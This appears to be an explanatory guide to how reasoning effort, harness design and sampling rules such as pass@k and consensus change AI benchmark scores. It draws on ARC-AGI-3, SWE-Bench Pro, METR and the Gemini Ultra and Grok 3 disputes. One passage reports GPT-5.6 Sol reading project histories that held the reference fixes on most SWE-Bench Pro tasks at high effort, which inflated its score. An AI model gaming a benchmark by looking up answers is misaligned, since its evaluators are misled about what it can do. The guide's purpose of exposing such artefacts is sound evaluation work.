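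Suppose an evaluator runs Terminal-Bench on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and leaves the effort unset for both, to treat them equally. Sol then runs at its default of medium and Opus 5 at its default of high. Going by Sun and colleagues' figures for Sol (68 tasks solved at medium, 76 at high), this could lower Sol's score by about nine percentage points. The evaluator might therefore report a clear win for Opus 5, even though the two models are about level when both run at max (89.1% for Opus 5 and 88.8% for Sol in DeepSeek's comparison table). If the evaluator replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and still left the effort unset, some of the change in score would come from a lower setting, because Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. The default also differs between OpenAI's pro products, with GPT-5.5 Pro set to high and GPT-5.6 in pro mode set to medium.

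The label "none" may not mean the lowest effort. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 with its thinking switched off, and it solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench, the same as at xhigh and far more than the 57.3% it solved at low. It would be odd for a model to do so much better with no reasoning than with a little. Their "none" runs probably switched off thinking without setting an effort level, so Sonnet 5 would have used its default, high, for everything else it wrote and did. If so, "none" in that table means high effort without private reasoning and does not belong below "low".

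The documentation can also be wrong or out of date. UK AISI lists the default for Claude Opus 4.7 as adaptive, meaning the model picks its own level, while Anthropic lists it as high. Checking which setting the server applied is more reliable. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) sent requests without an effort setting to GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and each response contained the value `medium`, which establishes the default for those models on that date. A response with no reasoning in it is weaker evidence of the setting, because the model may have had reasoning available and not used it.

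Moon also compared Claude Sonnet 5 with effort set to high against the same model with effort left out, which Anthropic says should make no difference. On 30 competition mathematics problems with five calls each, accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it, a gap well within chance. But the explicit setting cost about one cent more per call, and the 95% interval for that difference (0.2 to 2.0 cents) excludes zero. If Anthropic's description is right, the extra cost is also due to chance.

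If the response doesn't state the effort level, the tester can run a few hard tasks at low and high effort and compare the token counts. This would have revealed that the effort setting was being lost for gpt-oss on Amazon, which Epoch AI caught by running all three levels. A tester who ran only "high" would have had a plausible score and no reason to doubt it. But equal token counts don't always mean a fault. For example, DeepSeek's own servers currently run V4 Pro at high effort when a user requests low.

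### What higher effort does to scores

Sun and colleagues' study is useful because it varies effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed for each model and benchmark. They tested eight models on two sets of questions that take a single reply (AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond) and two benchmarks for agents (Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro). They made ten attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA question, but could afford only one run per agent task at each level. They also skipped max for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of the price, so xhigh is the top of the range here. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, in percent:

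| Benchmark | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight and gaining five. This is very weak evidence that too much reasoning does harm. If the extra effort made no difference, each of those 13 tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

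Sun and colleagues call such cases observed reversals, and say that execution variability could produce them even if higher effort never lowered a task's chance of success. As a check, they used published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if a model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at each increase in effort level. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12.

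Even under this stricter rule, a task can often count as lost by chance. If a model solves a task 30% of the time at both effort levels, it has a 76% chance of at least one success in the first four runs and a 24% chance of four failures in the next four, so the task would count as lost nearly one time in five. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. The study therefore shows that a run at higher effort may fail where a run at lower effort succeeded, which matters to a customer who pays for a single run, but it doesn't show that xhigh makes Sol worse at Terminal-Bench.

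The evidence that effort changes how a model works is much stronger. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's full history, which could include the reference fix, the repair that the project's programmers eventually made. Sol read it on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then built a corrected environment without the history and with almost no internet access, where Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Sol failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved no new ones, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008).

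Sol's score rose by 16 points between low and xhigh effort in the original environment, but was 59.1% at both levels in the corrected one. With only 44 tasks, a modest real gain could go undetected, but most of the apparent benefit of effort for this model probably came from looking up answers. All eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their highest setting in the corrected environment, though Kimi K3 still improved with effort, from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max. A tester who raises the effort should read some of the transcripts before crediting the gain to better reasoning.

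Higher effort also costs more when it isn't needed. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because the number of model calls nearly doubled. This is compatible with UK AISI's description of the setting as a ceiling, because a model can skip reasoning on a trivial prompt and still reason more at higher settings on any task that takes some work, as agent tasks nearly always do. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On one such set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the family, averaged 21.5 calls per task at none and 5.4 at low, and cost more than four times as much at none.

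In DeepSeek's tests of its own model, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and none of the eight scores fell. The gains varied widely. The score on a set of very hard competition problems rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, while GPQA Diamond, where the model already did well, rose by 1.3 points. With one harness for each benchmark, DeepSWE rose from 66.0% to 74.2% and Terminal-Bench from 82.4% to 90.6%.

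An appendix to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports results on the same two coding benchmarks with three harnesses each. More effort always produced more tokens, but accuracy followed "only loosely", with plateaus and dips at intermediate settings in most of the six combinations. The size of the gain also depended on the harness. As in the study by Sun and colleagues, accuracy mostly rose with effort on single-reply questions but rose unevenly on long agent tasks. Part of the unevenness is surely noise, since each agent task involves many steps that can go wrong. Token counts rose with every increase in effort in DeepSeek's tests, so they are a better check than accuracy that an effort setting is working.

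### Which level to run

The default effort level is the right one for judging a product as sold. The tester should still record which level was the default that day, because companies change defaults, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. If the tester writes only "default effort", readers a year later may not be able to tell which level was used.

Running every model at the same effort label, such as "high", doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, even though it makes both models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises customers moving from an older model to try their old setting and the one below it. The choice of label can also change which model scores higher. In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, Claude Sonnet 5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 70.8% to 68.5% when each runs at its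 default. Terra leads by 74.2% to 70.8% when both run at high, and Sonnet 5 leads by 75.3% to 74.2% at xhigh. All of these gaps could be due to chance, but a leaderboard would still rank the models by them. Matched labels work well for comparing two harnesses or two hosts with the same model. For different models, it makes more sense to match the average cost or the tokens used per task.

Running all tests at maximum effort suits a tester who wants to know what a model can do regardless of cost, and Anthropic recommends max for measuring a model's ceiling. The token and time limits must leave the model room to finish, or the test will measure those limits instead. The tester should also confirm that the model supports the top setting and that the setting wasn't changed along the way, since "max" often becomes "high". The highest level doesn't always get the highest score, so a tester who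 needs an upper bound should also try the next level down.

The most informative option is to run every level and plot the score against tokens or cost. Readers can then find the level that matches their own use and see whether a model leads throughout or only at higher token use or cost. This can be expensive. Sun and colleagues' runs of GPT-5.6 Sol alone cost about $1,500, even with one run per agent task and the max level left out. If running every level costs too much, the default and the highest are the two most useful levels to test. The levels in between can still matter a good deal to anyone paying for usage, since DeepSeek found that the last step up to effort 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for only marginal improvement.

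Testers who run all the levels may also be tempted to publish only the best score. With five levels and one run of each task at each level, luck will usually raise the best score a little, and a rival model tested at only one level doesn't get that advantage. A tester who wants a single figure can choose the level on a separate set of tasks and then run the benchmark at that level, or publish all five scores and say beforehand which level's score will be the headline.

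## How the harness changes what is measured

Two runs with the same weights and reasoning effort can get very different scores if they use different harnesses. In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing how the harness managed the model's memory. Five months earlier, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had tried replacing its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear improvement. What each harness did explains why the two results are compatible.

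### What a harness decides

ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because its official harness does very little. On each turn, the harness sends the model the current state of the game as text representing a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The model replies with a move, which the harness executes.

The harness supplies the prompt. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, prints the whole system prompt, which is five short sentences. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, that the last action in its reply will count, and that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. It does not mention that the score depends on the number of moves. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

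The harness also determines which tools the model has. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness provides none. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards and moving patrols, then one for combat, then one to predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

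How the harness handles memory is easier to overlook. UK AISI's Inspect software has an option for how much of the model's earlier reasoning to send back with each request. The choices are "none", "last", "all" and "auto", and the default is "auto". When the conversation outgrows the context window, the harness has to drop or summarise part of it.

Harnesses can also differ in how they handle replies they can't use. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes a harness that accepts either plain text containing the name of a move or a structured reply with exactly one move. If a structured reply is malformed, the harness prompts the model again. A stricter harness might count the same error as a wasted turn, and the model would score worse because of its formatting.

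Finally, the harness decides when to stop. ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by the formula

(human baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. To save money, the harness stops a model that has used five times the median human number of moves, when the level could earn it only about 4%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper therefore calls the loss negligible. That is true for the level in question, but later levels count for more (the last of five is worth a third of the game), and a model that the harness stops on level two never gets to try them.

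### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

When ARC Prize published the benchmark in spring 2026, its official leaderboard had a "no harness" rule. In practice, every model ran in the minimal harness described above, with the same prompt, because something still has to send the grids and execute the moves. ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model copes with a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and a clever harness can contain a lot of human preparation.

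ARC Prize had evidence for this concern. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then ran those harnesses on all 25. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without it. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, and the second shows that the harness's benefit didn't carry over to every game. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

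The leading models all scored 0.5% or less when ARC-AGI-3 launched. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics.

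OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributes Sol's lower scores to two features of the official harness. The first is that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the history had room for about 40 grids. People take around 50 moves to finish one level of a public game. The harness could therefore delete the start of a level before the model finished it, even if the model played as efficiently as a person.

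OpenAI built its own version of the harness on its Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces for programmers. This version retained the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, Sol's score at max effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.) These figures are for both changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

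OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence well, although the company had an obvious interest in a higher score and chose the settings its models are trained to work with. A model that has to rediscover the game on every move should score worse and use many more tokens, and both happened with the official harness. ARC Prize's own tests of a later model also support the explanation.

News reports often give the improvement as 7.8% to 38.3%, which mixes two sets of games. The 7.8% comes from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. The 38.3% comes from the 25 public games, where Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. Mixing the sets makes the gain look almost fivefold, but on the public games alone it is a little under threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* uses the mixed pair and also compares Sol's 38.3% with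 Opus 5's 30.2%. Those two scores come from different sets of games and different harnesses, so they can't establish which model is better.

There is also no reliable way to convert scores between the public and semi-private games. The spring paper describes the public games as materially easier. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder, with lower expected scores. Sol did better on the public games, which fits the older description.

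In its reply, ARC Prize said that official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Its co-founder, François Chollet, ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said general API settings are acceptable if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API customer can use them. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

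Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test because OpenAI lists both among the ordinary features of its API. The Duke harness fails it. Which features pass will change over time, because providers turn good harness ideas into API features. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted this and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

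Chollet's line also leaves open whether the official harness had treated providers equally. According to The Decoder, the main dispute was whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, the same minimal harness would have hurt Sol's results more than Opus 5's.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize had settled on running both kinds of test. Its Standard harness is the minimal one, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize reports these scores and costs on the semi-private games:

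| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

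Going from low to max effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter harness, which is too little to be meaningful when ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. The most likely reason is that the Provider Adapter harness retains Astra's reasoning between moves, while the Standard harness keeps only the reasoning that Astra writes in its notes. In the Standard harness, Astra has to work out the rest again on each move, and it can recover most of it at max effort but little at low effort. When the reasoning is retained, even a little on each move accumulates over dozens of moves, so Astra can work out the game at any effort setting.

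The Provider Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that more effort could hardly raise them. Effort might well make a difference in that harness too on harder games or with a weaker model.

Max is the cheapest effort level in both harnesses here, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro more effort cost more. The model has to process the history again with each move, so if extra thinking helps it understand the game and finish in fewer moves, that can save more than the thinking costs. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses.

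Many reports, including some by the technology news site TNW, also compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the minimal one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this and gives 62.7% against 7.8%, both from the minimal harness, as the fair comparison. This holds if ARC Prize did not change the harness between the two tests. But the headline overcorrects by crediting only the harness. Astra scored about 55 points more than Sol on the minimal harness, and changing the harness raised Astra's score by about another 37.

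It is still easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. ARC Prize promises to label the harness for every result, but the overview table in its *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 99.95% for GPT-6, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Readers need to look up which harness produced each figure before comparing any two.

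### The "none" row

The last row of ARC Prize's table is for Astra with reasoning effort set to "none", a setting the model shouldn't have. OpenAI lists Astra's effort levels as low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and in its guide to the model it advises anyone who previously used "none" to switch to low. According to UK AISI, the API returns an error when "none" is requested. It is therefore unclear what ARC Prize ran.

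Its software may have left out the effort setting, in which case Astra would have used its default of medium. The Standard results support this, since the "none" score and cost (35.2%, $49,791) are close to those for medium and far from those for low. This would be the same kind of mislabelling that probably explains Claude Sonnet 5's strangely good "none" result on Terminal-Bench.

The Provider Adapter results fit less well. There the cost rises steadily as effort falls, and "none" continues the trend beyond low, as a real setting below low would. ARC Prize published its results on the day of Astra's launch, so it must have tested the model earlier, and the API may have accepted "none" then. If it did, a model with no private reasoning beat the same model at low effort by 18 points on the Standard harness. This could be because a model that can't reason in private may reason in its visible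 reply, which is what the Standard harness preserves.

The scores alone can't settle the question. ARC Prize keeps its model configurations in an open-source repository, so anyone can look for the setting that the "none" runs sent. Until that setting is confirmed, it is safer to leave the "none" row out. TNW uses the row to show that Astra with no reasoning in one harness beats Astra at max in the other by 34 points. The low row supports the same point without the doubt, at 98.0% against 62.7%.

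### Harnesses for coding and office tasks

On ARC-AGI-3, the minimal harness did not provide something the model needed. In comparisons on coding tasks, the harnesses more often all work reasonably well, and the differences are usually smaller.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that an AI agent has to fix. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%. These are the widest gaps among several harnesses, so switching between two ordinary ones should make less difference. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up a benchmark for agents.

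In February 2026, METR compared its own harnesses with the developers' products. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the model completes about half the time. It mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

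To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, METR's own harness did better with GPT-5, but neither difference is statistically significant.

METR considered ways the comparison might be unfair to the products. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the limit of 8 million tokens per task, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. METR also concedes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for programming, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

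Some transcripts show why a good product can be only an average test harness. Codex and Claude Code are designed for a user who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although the test had no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the fourth step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

Harnesses with similar pass rates can also differ in how many tokens they use and how they fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, the pass rates of any two harnesses differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also failed in its own way with both models. OpenCode,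 for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger gaps when testing five models on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It compared ReAct with two harnesses that are more structured, one in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, and one in which it acts as planner, actor and rater in turn. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness.

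That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Part of the gap may also be due to the tools, since ReAct came with a web browser while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor.

The two structured harnesses had identical tools, so they make a cleaner comparison. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with the plan-first harness and 75.2% with the three-role one, although the confidence intervals overlap. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 84.3%, respectively. The same change of harness may therefore help one model but not another.

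Epoch AI says the harness affects weaker models most. Starace predicted the same and found it on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models he tested, was the most sensitive to the harness. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also a good reason to doubt that better models will make the choice of harness unimportant.

### Why METR found so little

The simplest explanation is that METR compared good harnesses with each other. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and it used those pairings. If it had compared Codex with ReAct on GPT-5, Codex might have looked better. Epoch AI and Starace report the gap between the best and the worst of several harnesses, which is bound to be larger than the gap between two strong ones.

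The harness's effect also depends on where the task keeps its information. In a programming task, the files record what the agent has done and the error messages show what is still wrong, so an agent that forgets its reasoning can read the code again. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules exist only in the model's understanding of what it has seen so far, so a harness that discards that understanding hurts performance much more. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using the Responses API, compared with 25 points on the public games from the harness it built on that API.

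Starace tested the models with their reasoning mode off, which probably widened the gaps between harnesses. A harness that makes the model write a plan replaces some of the thinking the model would do in reasoning mode. With reasoning on, the plain ReAct loop might have scored as well as the harness that required a plan.

A budget of 8 or 16 million tokens per task can hide a harness's inefficiency, because the agent usually still has enough tokens to finish. Under a tight limit, a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task would produce a large difference in score.

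METR's test could have missed a moderate effect. Codex fell behind in 85.5% of the samples, which is weak evidence of a real disadvantage, and a larger set of tasks might have confirmed it. The result supports METR's conclusion that its published time horizons would not be very different if it had used the developers' products, but it doesn't show that harnesses rarely matter.

### Common harness, provider's harness, or both

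Epoch AI recommends comparing models on a common harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, and warns that a tester who customises the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than scores. Starace cites Ndzomga, who evaluated 33 harnesses and found that the order of the models stayed stable even where their scores were hard to predict.

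Using the same harness for every model is fair only if it doesn't switch off something that one provider's models depend on. Before the main run, the tester should find out which API the harness uses for each provider, whether earlier reasoning carries over between steps, and what happens when the context window fills. It is often a good compromise to give every model the same tools and limits but let each use its provider's general context management. To decide which settings to allow, the tester can apply Chollet's two conditions, that the settings were not made for the benchmark and that every customer can use them.

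A test of the product as sold needs the provider's own harness. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, METR's results give reason not to assume that this harness will perform best. The tester should try it and at least one plain agent loop on a few practice tasks, then use whichever does better.

Running both harnesses on the full benchmark is worth the money when tasks are long and the model has to learn as it goes, because the choice of harness has made the most difference on those tasks. Each score then needs a label with the harness's name and version, and readers should compare only scores from the same harness. A tester who can't afford two full runs can try the second harness on a sample of tasks. If the results are close, the headline score probably doesn't depend much on the harness.

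If the harnesses' scores are far apart, the next step is to read the transcripts of the tasks where one harness did much worse, as METR did. Some of that harness's failures occurred because the scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained an extra space or line break, not because of the model or the way it worked. METR rescored those runs before making any comparisons.

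## Setting and reporting token budgets and numbers of attempts

After fixing the weights, reasoning effort and harness, a tester still has to decide how many attempts a model gets at each task, how to combine those attempts into one score, and when to stop each attempt. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and gets 16 attempts, its expected score is 97% under one common scoring rule and can be as low as 23% under another.

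### How several attempts become one score

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, pass@1 is 20% and pass@16 is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%.

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c were correct. Using c/n as p in the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The usual estimator avoids this:

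1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the estimator gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success. Suppose a model succeeds once in four attempts and the tester wants pass@2. Three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate is 50%. The first formula, with p = 0.25, gives 44%.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, and the average single-attempt score isn't enough to calculate it. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, pass@1 is 20% and pass@16 is 97%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@1 and pass@16 are both 20%. Real benchmarks fall in between. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a gpt-oss model at high effort 80 times on each of 3,600 graduate-level questions.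 Overall, 45% of its answers were correct. The model got 341 questions right every time and 650 wrong every time. If every question had been equally hard, it would have answered practically all of them correctly at least once.

pass@k matters to a user only if the answers can be checked, and it also rewards guessing. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time, so pass@16 says almost nothing about a multiple-choice test.

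Consensus@k submits the most common of k answers, so it doesn't require a way to check them. Suppose that the model in the example gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and that each of its other answers is rare. With 16 attempts, the correct answer gets the most votes about 23% of the time and ties with the common wrong one about 12% of the time. More attempts make the correct answer less likely to win, because the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. The correct answer wins about 11% of the time with 64 attempts and 1% with 256. If every wrong answer were rare, more attempts would instead raise the chance of being right from 20% to near certainty.

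In best-of-n, a selector, which may be another AI model or a simple scoring rule, picks one of n answers to submit. A perfect selector would achieve pass@n, one that chose at random would do no better than a single attempt, and a bad one can do worse. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition mathematics problems from a Qwen3 model. A single answer was right 75.6% of the time, and 91.7% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 80. Submitting the most common answer scored 78.3%. Submitting the answer whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model scored only 65.8%. Having more answers to choose from makes it more likely that a wrong one will get a very high score from the selector.

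| Rule | What it requires | Expected score on the example task with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the attempts | Nothing more | 20% |
| pass@16 | A way to recognise a correct answer | 97% |
| consensus@16 | Answers short enough to match exactly | 23%, plus 12% ties |
| best-of-16 | A selector | Anything from 0% to 97% |

"We ran each question 16 times" could therefore describe four different scores. In the first row, the extra attempts only make the estimate more precise, so readers can still compare the result with other single-attempt scores. In the other rows, the extra attempts change what the tester measures.

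### Gemini Ultra and the 32 samples

The best-known dispute over sampling rules began in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Google said the model was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 90.04% against the experts' 89.8%. Google's blog post put this score next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, as The Algorithmic Bridge recounted at the time in *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* But GPT-4 had answered each question once, after seeing five examples in the prompt ("5-shot"), while Gemini Ultra had reasoned through each question 32 times.

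The full figures were in Google's *Gemini*, the technical report that came out with the model:

| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Once, choosing the most probable answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 times, consensus | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 times, consensus with a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra is ahead only in the last row, where each model submitted the consensus answer if enough of its 32 samples agreed and otherwise submitted the single answer it gave without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions that were not part of the test. GPT-4 gained nothing from the fallback. For Gemini Ultra, taking 32 samples added one point and the fallback added five, so even a label such as "32 samples" would have omitted the part of the rule that raised its score most.

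The Decoder noticed the discrepancy in its coverage of the launch. About a week later, it reported that Microsoft had used its own, more elaborate prompting method to get GPT-4 to 90.10%, 0.06 percentage points above Gemini Ultra. By then, each model had led the other on the same exam, depending on the procedure, without any change to either model's weights.

### Grok 3 and the 64 samples

A similar argument followed the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company gave the model's score on the 2025 AIME as 93.3% and said that it came from "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", another name for consensus@64. An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing such scores with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, which was a single-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives both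 kinds of score for the xAI models:

| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | not given |

With one attempt each, o3-mini beats both xAI models. With consensus of 64, both xAI models score higher than o3-mini does with one attempt, but without a consensus score for o3-mini, readers can't tell which company's model would do better under the same conditions. Using consensus also reverses the order of the two xAI models, although Grok 3's resulting 2.5-point lead amounts to less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

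The objection was fair for AIME 2025 but didn't apply to all of xAI's claims. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode still beat o3-mini at high effort on three other benchmarks, including AIME 2024.

xAI named its rule in the text, and Google printed the comparable scores in its report. In both cases the information was available, but it didn't travel with the number that people repeated. A tester can prevent this by putting the rule in the name of the score ("93.3%, consensus of 64") and by always publishing the single-attempt score as well, since that is the one most likely to have a counterpart elsewhere.

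### When a limit cuts off the answer

A model usually writes its reasoning before its answer, so a low output limit can cut off the answer and make the model fail a task it was about to solve.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how large this effect can be. He ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set and changed only the maximum length of the response:

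| Limit in tokens | Score | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

No tester would set a limit of eight tokens for a mathematics test, but one might well keep a limit of 256 from an older test in which the model only had to name a category. The resulting score of 52% looks believable, so without the last column the tester would have no reason to investigate. That column is a sign that the limit may be too low, but it doesn't count lost marks, because a response can hit the limit after giving the correct answer. At 256 tokens the model got about 680 problems right but finished only about 540 responses, so at least 140 of its correct answers came from responses that were cut off.

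Private reasoning also counts toward a total token limit. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept a total limit of 256 tokens, reasoning used all 256 on average and left none for the answer. The model scored 8.4%, compared with 51.55% under the same limit without thinking. A tester comparing these scores might conclude that thinking made the model worse at arithmetic.

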